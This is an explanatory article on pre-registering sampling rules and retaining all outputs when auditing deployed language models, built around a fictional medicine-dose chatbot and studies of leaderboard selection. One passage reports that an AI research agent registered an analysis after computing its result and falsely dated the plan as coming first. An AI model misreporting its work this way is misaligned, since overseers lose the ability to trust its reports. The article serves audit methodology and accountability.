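# Pre-registration and full output retention in audits of AI systems

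## What an audit of a deployed AI system asks its reader to trust

In an audit of an AI system, someone checks the system against a stated claim or requirement and reports the result to others. For a language model in public use, the evidence is usually a sample of its answers. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts, scores the answers and publishes a figure. The auditor decides which answers go into the figure, and readers seldom see the rest. Two safeguards address this problem. Pre-registration means depositing the rules for sampling and analysis, with a trustworthy date, before the outputs exist. Full output retention means keeping every output, including failed, refused, repeated and excluded ones.

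Clinical trials have long required registration, and psychology took it up after many of its findings failed to replicate. In one large project of 2015, as Vaccaro recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results and only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro wants the same discipline for experiments on AI models, where another run costs seconds and pennies. Auditing has a similar need. Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), while no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

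### Why an audit estimates a rate

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely piece. Each answer produced this way is called a draw, and the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one draw and an unsafe one on the next.

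In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random choices). Depending on the model, the outcome for 18% to 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% changed, partly because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. Large commercial models may be steadier, but studies of medical advice have also found considerable variation. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system assessed each patient's medication ten times from identical inputs, and its assessments were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

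A single answer is little evidence of how a system behaves, so an audit has to estimate how often the system fails. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the provider's claim is true, and rejects it only if the evidence would be improbable under that presumption. Small samples are weak evidence. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, a sample of 50 independent answers will contain no unsafe ones about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

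### Who audits, and what a conformity assessment adds

Cen and Alur sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor works for the provider, the company that runs the system and controls access to it. An external auditor is an independent firm that the provider hires, usually under a contract that sets the scope. A third-party auditor has no such contract. Examples include regulators, journalists and non-profit organizations. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "third party" to independent firms even when the audited company pays them, so readers who see the term should check who paid for the audit. Each kind of auditor can gain from a particular result: a provider wants its system to pass, a hired firm wants the next contract, and an academic may find that a failure makes a better paper.

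A conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems before they reach the market and again after any substantial modification. Either the provider or a notified body (an authorized outside organization) carries it out, depending on whether suitable technical standards exist. Cen and Alur count it as a form of audit, and the two overlap. But a conformity assessment checks requirements set by law, such as safety, transparency and human oversight, and the provider must pass it to sell the product. An audit can test any claim at any time, and its only result may be a published report.

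### A health chatbot and its 1% claim

A fictional provider runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicines. The provider claims that at most 1% of the chatbot's answers about doses are unsafe.

Real models make this kind of error. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, five times each. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. It had checked the daily limit of 4,000 mg but missed the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses they should have rejected. These figures make a 1% claim about another product worth checking, but they do not refute it, since about half of the questions described a dose that breaks the rules, probably a far higher share than ordinary users send, and several of the models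 are small or old.

Suppose an auditor tests the chatbot and reports only that 100 dose questions produced no unsafe result and that the claim is therefore upheld. A reader cannot tell from this how many responses the auditor sampled, which ones they dropped, when they chose the rule for passing, or whether they tested the system that the public uses.

Full output retention shows how many draws the auditors made and which ones they dropped. Auditors who report "one hundred questions" may have made 100 draws, or 500, or may be reporting only the last of several runs after the earlier ones went badly. A run ledger, the ordered record of every query attempted and what came back, shows which it was, provided that nobody sent queries outside it. It also shows which outputs the auditors excluded. Dropping an empty reply after a network fault is harmless, but dropping every answer in which the chatbot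 hedged can decide the outcome.

A reader cannot tell from the outputs whether the auditor set the pass rule, the condition under which the system passes, before or after seeing them. Pre-registering the rule in a dated deposit establishes which came first. The deposit also commits the auditor to specific wording, settings and exclusions. Vaccaro points out that these choices often leave no trace in a published paper.

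Neither pre-registration nor full output retention shows whether an auditor tested the chatbot as the public sees it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' questions, three times each, through ChatGPT's consumer website and through the programming interface (API) that most evaluations use. Both nominally used GPT-5.3, but answers averaged 377 words on the website and 268 through the API, and they differed in formatting and in how often they invited the user to continue. Medical content differed much less. The study did not grade answers as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't show whether an audit through the API would misestimate the rate of unsafe answers.

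Published evaluations often leave such matters out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.15 for how the evaluation worked, but only 0.35 for the access and resources behind it and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and paid. The scores measure only reporting, so the work behind a thin report may have been careful, but its reader cannot tell.

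### A plan without a record, and a record without a plan

Suppose the health chatbot's auditor registers a protocol with five draws per question and no exclusions, then reports having followed it. Without the ledger, the reader has only the auditor's word for that. The reader also needs evidence that the plan came before the results. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI research agent registered one analysis a day after computing the result, in a document that falsely described the registration as coming first. The paper discloses the error and withdraws the document. Readers can check the order themselves only if the plan and the result both carry dates that nobody can change undetected.

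A complete record without a plan has a different weakness, which is that it cannot show whether the auditor chose how to count the answers before or after seeing them. Suppose the auditor kept all 500 answers, five to each of the 100 questions, and eight were unsafe, each to a different question. Counted by answer, the unsafe rate is 1.6%, which is above the provider's ceiling, though by a margin that chance could produce. Kousar and colleagues, whose benchmark tested models' decisions, took the most common of five answers as the model's final one. By that method the health chatbot's unsafe rate is zero, because no question drew more than one unsafe answer. Counted by questions that drew at least one unsafe answer, the rate is 8%. Only the count by answer matches the provider's claim, and a user who receives the one unsafe answer gets no benefit from the other four. The auditor's published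 finding, "no unsafe result", rests on the majority vote, which the auditor may have planned to use from the start or switched to after seeing 1.6%.

The spread of results grows with the number of choices. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. If every output had been published, readers could have found all of these results, but they still would not have known which combination the researcher had set out to test.

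Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, used both safeguards in a study of language models as judges of other models' work. They fixed every threshold in advance and logged 52,988 request attempts in an append-only audit trail, whose entries cannot be changed. The judge failed their test because its rankings agreed at only 0.78, below the required 0.99, when they sent byte-identical requests again the next day. Because the threshold was on file, they could not have lowered it unnoticed, and the complete trail let them rule out lost or altered requests. But every recorded metadata field had stayed constant while the answers changed, so they could not tell from the trail what had happened on the provider's side. They conclude that a model's name on a shared endpoint does not identify a fixed instrument.

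### How much access an audit needs

An auditor's access determines what they can learn about the provider's side. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the usual levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each choice of word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the calculations it performs on each input, and can train it further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, deployment details and the provider's own test results.

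When a provider tests its own system, it has every form of access, while outsiders have only what it chooses to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that stable access for outside evaluators guards against this, because independent repetition makes it harder for a developer to show only its best runs. A provider can still register a protocol and hand over a ledger of its own tests, which is better than a figure alone, but the reader then also relies on the provider for the ledger's completeness.

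Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that black-box access, which the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on, was inadequate. There are too many possible inputs to test, so any set of prompts can miss rare failures and hidden triggers. An auditor who sees only answers cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box methods can search for failures far more efficiently, and further training can bring out harmful abilities that normally stay hidden. They also thought a weak audit could do harm by giving the public confidence that the evidence does not support.

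Later the same year, Cen and Alur defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. They argue that training data, training methods and a model's design are poor substitutes for querying the finished model, because systems that share all three can still behave quite differently. Queries also protect trade secrets, and the same test can be used on many systems. Cen and Alur accept that black-box evidence is not always sufficient, because auditors cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from it, but they doubt that auditors often need access to the entire training pipeline.

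The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, and the evidence an audit needs depends largely on the claim being audited. "At most 1% of dose answers are unsafe" is a claim about outputs, and draws are the most direct evidence for it. White-box access would help to find the worst cases, but it would not by itself show how often ordinary users meet them. However, no finite number of safe draws can establish that the chatbot never recommends a lethal dose.

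Black-box results are guaranteed to reflect a deployed system's behavior only if the endpoint serves that system in its deployed configuration. The differences that Pu and colleagues found show that an auditor cannot assume this. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

More recent proposals divide access into levels. Charnock and colleagues place black-box access with minimal information at the lowest of three levels. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first, which they call the peak of current practice, combines black-box access to several versions of a model with limited non-public information. At the second, auditors would also develop statistical signatures of the models they test, to confirm that these are the ones the company has deployed.

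## How selective reporting distorts a result

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Even if every published figure is correct, the reader gets a wrong estimate, because the missing results would have moved it closer to the true value.

### Repeating the run and reporting the best

Suppose the health chatbot's true unsafe rate is 2%, twice what its provider claims, and the pass rule allows at most 3 unsafe answers in 300. A typical run contains about 6, so the chatbot usually fails. But the count varies by chance. If the answers are independent, the probability of exactly k unsafe ones is

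P(k) = C(300, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(300−k)

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 300. This gives 0.23% for no unsafe answers, 1.43% for one, 4.36% for two and 8.83% for three. The total is 14.85%, so a single run passes about 15% of the time.

Now suppose the auditor does ten independent runs, each with new questions, and publishes the best. All ten fail with probability 0.8515^10, or about 20%, so at least one passes about 80% of the time. With five runs, the chance of at least one pass is still 55%. The published run is genuine, and a reader who checked all 300 answers would find nothing wrong. Publishing all ten runs would reveal the problem, because the 3,000 answers together would contain about 60 unsafe ones, and the chance of 30 or fewer is below one in 10,000.

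An auditor who wants a failure can use the same method. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, has a 6.5% chance of failing one run and about a 49% chance of failing at least one of ten runs.

Repeated runs of the same evaluation can produce very different scores. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 full runs of one configuration on the same 95 tool-use tasks scored between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%. Publishing only the best run would have overstated the mean by more than 7 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for each run. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax-M2 earned an average rating of 1832 in one run over eight programming contests and 1483 in another on the same problems.

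Larger test sets reduce the variation but do not remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times each on 500 coding tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not help.

### Stopping when the result looks good

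An auditor can also improve the result of a single run by choosing when to stop. Suppose the auditor checks the count after 100, 200 and 300 answers, and reports a pass as soon as the unsafe rate is 1% or less. The chatbot with a 2% rate has a 40% chance of passing at the first check, since 100 answers often contain one unsafe answer or none. The later checks raise its overall chance of passing to about 45%, compared with 15% if the auditor always waits for 300 answers. If the chatbot passed at the first check, the report would describe a sample of 100 answers, and readers would not know that the auditor would have continued after a failure.

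Auditors can legitimately stop early if their analysis allows for it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes tests based on e-values, which are running measures of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1 across audits, no matter when the auditor stops. It therefore reaches 20 in at most 5% of audits, even if the auditor checks it after every answer.

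*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the auditor starts with a range of plausible rates and updates it with the data. The updated range depends only on the starting range and the data, so the auditor's reason for stopping doesn't matter. The method can go wrong if the model changes during the session or the auditor picks later questions based on earlier answers. It also doesn't limit how often a bad system passes, which an e-value test can do. A plain percentage with a pass mark has neither the Bayesian method's protection nor the e-value test's.

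### Rewording, retrying and excluding

Rewording a prompt can change the chatbot's true failure rate, as well as the rate measured by chance in a particular run. If ten wordings are equally difficult for the chatbot, choosing the best result is the same as choosing the best of ten runs. But some wordings are easier than others. To answer "Can I take four 500 mg tablets now?" safely, the chatbot has to check the limit for a single dose of paracetamol, which GPT-4o-mini failed to do in Kousar and colleagues' test. "Is 2,000 mg above the maximum single dose?" mentions that limit in the question. An auditor who uses only the easier wording will get a low unsafe rate however many answers they collect, but few users will phrase their questions that way.

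Trying out prompts is often a normal part of designing a test. Vaccaro points out that a researcher who tried fifteen wordings has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have kept the final one because it produced the expected result. Researchers using Vaccaro's registration template are therefore asked for the history of their pilot tests.

Retrying has a larger effect. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its coding tasks on a single attempt, and 52.9% at least once when given five attempts at each. The five-attempt figure can be a fair measure for a programmer who has automatic tests and can discard failed attempts, but someone who asks a chatbot about a dose gets one answer and may have no way to check it.

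If every dose question has the same 2% chance of an unsafe answer, and the auditor replaces each unsafe answer with one new draw, the rate falls to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02) and the chatbot is almost certain to pass. More realistically, the failures may cluster. If they all come from 4% of questions, each of which gets an unsafe answer half the time, the overall rate is still 2%, but a single retry cuts it only to 1%. The chatbot then passes 65% of the time, which is still more than four times as often as it should. Retrying after a network fault doesn't distort the result in this way, as long as the decision to retry doesn't depend on what an answer contains.

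Auditors can reasonably disagree about how to count refusals, in which the chatbot declines to answer. Suppose 300 draws include 3 answers with dangerous advice and 60 refusals. Counting every draw, the unsafe rate is 1.0% and the chatbot passes. Leaving out the refusals gives 3 in 240, or 1.25%, and it fails. Now suppose that 5 of the refusals went to people who had already taken too much and needed to be told to get help. An auditor who scores those as unsafe gets 8 in 300, or 2.7%. Because each method is defensible, it is easy to choose one after seeing the totals.

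### Changing the metric

An auditor can keep every answer and still change the result by changing what the figure measures. For example, the majority vote in the previous section reduced the count of unsafe answers from eight to zero. The coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. All three figures come from the same ten runs.

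In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, such choices multiplied to 2,430 combinations: nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. For each combination, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

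That spread is wide enough to support opposite conclusions. A researcher could have picked three models from three companies that all showed a human-like effect and presented their agreement as evidence that the effect was robust. Vaccaro offers the simulation only as an illustration, and some of the spread must reflect real differences between models and between questions. But the researcher would still mislead readers by presenting the effect as a general fact about language models.

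### Testing several private versions of a model

The best-documented case of selection among versions of a model concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote between them.

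Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025 they also sampled contests on the live site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its release of the Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images. Providers saw their private scores and did not have to publish them.

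The researchers could not see those scores either, so they estimated the benefit in two other ways. One was a simulation in which they drew the true scores of a provider's variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50. With ten variants, the highest score was about 100 points above the mean, but an appendix to the revised paper gives a gain of only 50 points from 20 variants. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants. The appendix's figure requires about 27. The simulation shows that the best score rises with the number of variants, but the size of the gain depends on the spread the researchers assumed.

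The researchers also tested the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena disputed much of this. It called the simulation's variance "arbitrarily chosen" and estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that its published policy let any provider test several variants before release.

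The overlap confirms that the copies differed only by chance, but it does not answer the criticism, because a provider that can publish the higher of two chance results gains from that difference. The two sides' estimates of this gain are close. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate about 18 points from an approximate formula, and an exact calculation on their assumptions gives about 14.

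The larger disagreement is about variants whose true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 56 points from testing 50 variants, and most of that gain remains no matter how many votes are collected. The paper treats this as bias. Arena replies that a provider which finds and releases its best model has made a real improvement. Arena is right as long as the provider releases the model it tested. Willison recalls that the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

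In May 2025 LMArena (2025), as the operator was then called, began to mark scores as "provisional" if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, until 2,000 votes arrived after release. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, makes any score based on pre-release votes preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes remove luck from the winner's score because they come after the selection. But providers may still test several variants and see the results in private, so readers do not learn how many lost. Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

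The health chatbot's provider could likewise test ten versions and release the safest, which would benefit its users. It would then need to test that version again on new questions, because the best of ten scores is partly luck.

### Why similar variants count as fewer tries

The 80% figure for the best of ten runs assumes that the runs are independent, but they are less so if the auditor reuses the same 300 questions. In the example where 4% of questions cause all the failures, a model will do badly in every run on a set that happens to contain many of those questions. The best of ten runs on one set therefore passes about 55% of the time. Results from variants of one model are also less independent, because the variants tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

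Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out what this means for a published ranking. A provider privately scores k variants and submits the best, which then leads a rival model by some margin. They calculate how often a lead that large would arise if none of the variants were truly better than the rival. Chance leads are most likely when every variant exactly equals the rival, so they use that case. The probability that the best variant's lead M exceeds m is then

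P(M > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

Here ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and G is the part of the lead that all the variants share, such as the rival's luck. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a given G, the variants differ only by their individual luck. Raising Φ to the power k gives the probability that all k variants stay below m, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that at least one exceeds m. Picking the highest score benefits only from individual luck, which shrinks as ρ rises, until at ρ = 1 all 27 scores are the same.

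For 27 variants, an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival, Yang and Chen obtain these values:

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed (standard errors) | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.707 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |

So 27 variants can be equivalent to about 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on which of the four intermediate correlations applies. Yang and Chen chose these correlations as illustrations.

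Outsiders know neither the number of hidden variants (k) nor the correlation between them (ρ), so Yang and Chen calculate, for each possible correlation, the largest number of hidden variants at which the published lead would still count as evidence. They call the result a sensitivity curve. The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed test questions, has a lead that still counts as evidence with up to 7 hidden variants if every pair correlates at 0.42 or more, and with up to 30 if every pair correlates at 0.86 or more. These figures allow for uncertainty in the other inputs. The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because a family with a high average correlation may include one unusual variant, which gives the provider another real chance of a lucky score.

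Hidden selection was a secondary problem for most of that leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked directly above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the provider had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while the test requires 1.64. The models may still have differed in quality, but their scores were too close to show it. Selection matters for the few leads large enough to pass an ordinary test.

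### Why a reader cannot correct for an unknown number of tries

A reader who knew the number of tries could allow for it. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tries, is valid however the tries are correlated, although it is too strict when they are similar. But the published result doesn't show how many tries there were. If the chatbot's auditor reports 3 unsafe answers in 300, this could be the only run or the best of ten. For a chatbot with a 2% unsafe rate, the chance of reporting 3 or fewer unsafe answers is 15% with a single run and 80% with the best of ten.

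The correlation is just as hard for readers of a published ranking to estimate, because nobody outside the company has seen the variants. Yang and Chen could measure it because they trained five variants of a small model themselves and had all the results. The typical correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, and 0.46 when they used the score that the leaderboard ranks by. It rose to 0.92 when they allowed for chance in which subjects the test covered as well as in which questions. The method also assumes that the provider fixed its set of variants in advance, so it offers no guarantee if the provider used the scores to design new ones.

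Disclosing the number of tries would help, but Yang and Chen note that a declared count does not prove how the provider chose its candidates. With the results of every candidate, an analyst can measure the correlations directly and make a more precise correction. In the chatbot example, a reader with the complete record can simply add up all ten runs and find about 60 unsafe answers in 3,000.

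## Writing the sampling protocol

The sampling protocol specifies which prompts the auditor sends, how often and with what settings, and how the auditor scores and counts the answers. All the distortions in the previous section came from choices the auditor could still make after seeing some results. The protocol has to settle those choices before the auditor sees any results, in enough detail that a stranger could run the audit from it.

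### The claim, the users and the questions

The protocol starts with the exact wording of the claim. If the auditor writes only that the chatbot "is safe on doses", they can decide later whether a figure such as 1% refers to answers, questions or users.

The protocol next specifies the population of uses that the claim covers: who is asking, in what language and about which medicines. If it doesn't, an auditor can raise the unsafe rate by adding questions about doses that break the rules, like those in Kousar and colleagues' test, or lower it by adding easy questions, and call either mixture typical.

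The source of the questions matters for the same reason. The provider's own logs would be closest to real use, but the provider would then be supplying the test questions. Questions written by auditors reflect what the auditors expect people to ask. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 researcher-written questions about bacterial vaginosis to five public chatbots. All five produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content, and the study recommends using authentic questions in future. The health chatbot's auditor therefore uses questions from a pharmacists' helpline. The auditor will have to mention in the report that the helpline's callers may have harder problems than the chatbot's users.

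The protocol must also specify how the auditor draws questions from this archive. "At random" is too vague, because an auditor can draw several random samples and keep the most convenient one. Using a random seed that nobody can know until after registration, such as a lottery result, prevents this.

### The system and its settings

An auditor who has not named the system and endpoint in advance can try the website, the app and the programming interface, then report whichever suits them. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of nutrition advice, compared the products that users see, with their settings recorded, rather than the underlying models. The product is also the right unit for the health chatbot, because the claim concerns the answers that the public receives.

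For audits through a programming interface, Vaccaro asks for the dated model identifier, the interface version and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. A public website may not show a version, so the protocol has to set a short period for running the queries.

The protocol then specifies the system prompt and tools. An auditor who adds "check the maximum single dose first" to the prompt may correct the fault that the audit should find. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the order of the questions can also affect the answers.

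Temperature and other decoding settings can change a result even if the wording stays the same, and so can batching (putting several items into one prompt). Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, gave models 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which were AI-generated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none when it received the reviews one at a time and 13% when it received them in batches of ten. Grok 4.20 flagged none at temperature 0 and 6% at temperature 2. A researcher who wanted to find AI-written reviews could have chosen batching or the higher temperature.

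Limits on length and time also affect a model's answers. A low limit on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes) can cut off a warning at the end of an answer, while a high limit may give the model more room to check its work than it has when answering users.

The number of draws per prompt depends on the claim being audited. For a fixed number of answers, asking many questions once gives a more precise overall rate than asking fewer questions repeatedly, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. Repeated draws help measure consistency, but the provider made no claim about that. If the protocol doesn't fix the number of draws, an auditor can make extra draws where the first answer was bad and present them as planned.

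### Failed answers, scoring and stopping

Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid output once with the same settings and excluded it if it failed again. They discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were invalid. These rules are reasonable for researchers who use a model to label data, but not for a safety audit, because users receive invalid outputs too, such as a garbled answer about a dose. The health chatbot's auditor retries only when no text arrives and sends everything else to the scorers.

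Refusals stay in the total. A refusal counts as unsafe if the person needed urgent help and the chatbot did not tell them to get it. Under this rule, a chatbot that refused all routine questions could pass easily while being useless, so the report must give the refusal rate next to the unsafe rate.

If the scorers and their instructions are not fixed in advance, an auditor can change either after a bad result. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain, offers a good example. The researchers built a reference framework for each question, had experts score the answers independently, measured their agreement and settled disagreements by consensus. Scorers should not know the running total of unsafe answers, because someone who knows that a fourth means failure may hesitate to record it. If a language model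 does the scoring, Vaccaro's template requires the model's version, its exact instructions and a procedure for refusals and disagreements between evaluators.

The auditor then names one primary measure. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* made patient-facing safety its primary outcome and listed seven secondary ones, including accuracy, empathy and readability. If none of the eight were primary, an auditor could headline the most favorable result.

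The stopping rule specifies when sampling ends and what happens if something goes wrong. The studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* registered "kill conditions" along with their budgets and stopping rules. Without such conditions, an auditor can abandon a run that is going badly and blame a technical problem.

Finally, the protocol describes any pilot work. Otherwise, an auditor could run the whole audit ten times as "pilots" and register the version that passed. To prevent this, Vaccaro's template requires a pilot history covering how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. A dishonest researcher can still lie, but putting a false statement on file is riskier than not mentioning the pilots.

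### A one-page protocol for the health chatbot

The sample size and pass rule below come from the earlier example and are provisional, since the next section explains how to calculate them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of the chatbot's answers about medicine doses are unsafe. |
| Population | Questions in English from the public about how much of a medicine to take or give, and how often. |
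| Source of questions | 6,000 dose questions that callers put to an independent pharmacists' helpline last year, without personal details. |
| Selection | Random order, using the first national lottery result after registration as the seed. The auditor starts at the top and does not skip or reword any question. |
| System and endpoint | The public website, without logging in, for five days from the Monday after the lottery draw. The auditor notes any version label. |
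| System prompt and tools | The provider's defaults, with no added instructions. Each question starts a new conversation. |
| Decoding settings | The website's defaults, which users cannot see or change. |
| Draws per question | One, with one question per message. |
| Length and time limits | The website's own length limit. The auditor waits two minutes for text to appear. |
| Retries | Only if no text appears, up to three attempts in all. After that, the next question on the list takes its place. The ledger keeps every attempt. |
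| Refusals and unreadable answers | Both count as answers. A refusal is unsafe if the person needs urgent help and the chatbot does not say so. Scorers judge a broken answer by what a user could read. |
| Definition of unsafe | Following the answer could take the person above a dose limit in the medicine's official leaflet, lead them to take a medicine that the leaflet rules out for them, or delay help after an overdose. |
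| Scorers | Two pharmacists, working separately and without the running total. A third decides where they disagree. |
| Primary measure | Unsafe answers divided by all answers. |
| Secondary measure | Refusals divided by all answers. |
| Sample size and pass rule | 300 answers. The chatbot passes if at most 3 are unsafe. |
| Stopping rule | Sampling stops at 300 answers, and scoring starts only then. If the five days run out first, the auditor publishes the answers as an incomplete audit without a verdict. An update to the chatbot does not stop the audit. |
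| Pilot work | 40 other questions from the same archive, with one unsafe answer. The pharmacists then rewrote the scoring rule for liquid medicines once. |

The line about updates is there because the provider could otherwise end an audit at will by releasing a new version.

### What three templates add

Several recent studies of health chatbots, including those on nutrition and lung cancer, follow a reporting checklist called CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool). It covers many of the same facts as a registration template, such as model identifiers, query dates and scoring methods. But researchers can complete the checklist after the results are in, whereas they fill in a registration template beforehand. The bacterial vaginosis study had no registered protocol and reports only that its researchers set their criteria before formal scoring began, by which time they could have read the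 answers.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest of the three templates. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The team registers its plan at the end of the third phase and files a final report, explaining any deviations, at the end of the sixth. This template adds the reasoning behind the protocol, such as who will use the result and why the team chose one method over another. It has less on the details of a run. The team gives the system's name and version in the planning phases, but records configurations only during data collection.

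One step in PREP-Eval conflicts with full output retention. When preparing the data, the team is supposed to remove incomplete, duplicated or corrupted records. If a chatbot gives the same answer twice, those are two results, and an incomplete answer may be the kind of failure the auditor is looking for. An auditor using the template should mark such records and keep them.

Vaccaro's template gives the most detail about the run. Besides the pilot history, it requires the full text of every prompt, the generation settings, limits on retries and rules for exclusions. Researchers who plan to test several wordings or models must list them all in advance and report them all. The template also allows staged designs, in which the researcher registers a rule for changing the design, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. Because Vaccaro wrote it for behavioral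 experiments, an auditor has to add the provider's claim and the population that claim covers.

Thomas and colleagues adapted the short form from the registration website AsPredicted. Its first question is whether any data already exist, and *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* marks "Yes" as a discouraged answer. Thomas and colleagues can answer "No" with certainty because they register before the model is released, but an auditor of a deployed chatbot can only promise that they have not yet sent it the sampled questions.

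Their adaptation has eight fields. Researchers must write the outcome as a formula over valid outputs, define "valid", and describe the eligible models precisely enough that an outsider could tell whether a new release qualifies. The adaptation is too short for the health chatbot because it has no separate field for pilot work or for people who score answers, but its standard of precision is worth applying to every field in a longer protocol.

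### Confirmatory and exploratory results

A confirmatory result answers a question the auditor registered, using the method they registered. An exploratory result is a pattern the auditor noticed in the outputs. Exploratory results can be true and important, but the pass rule's error rate doesn't apply to them.

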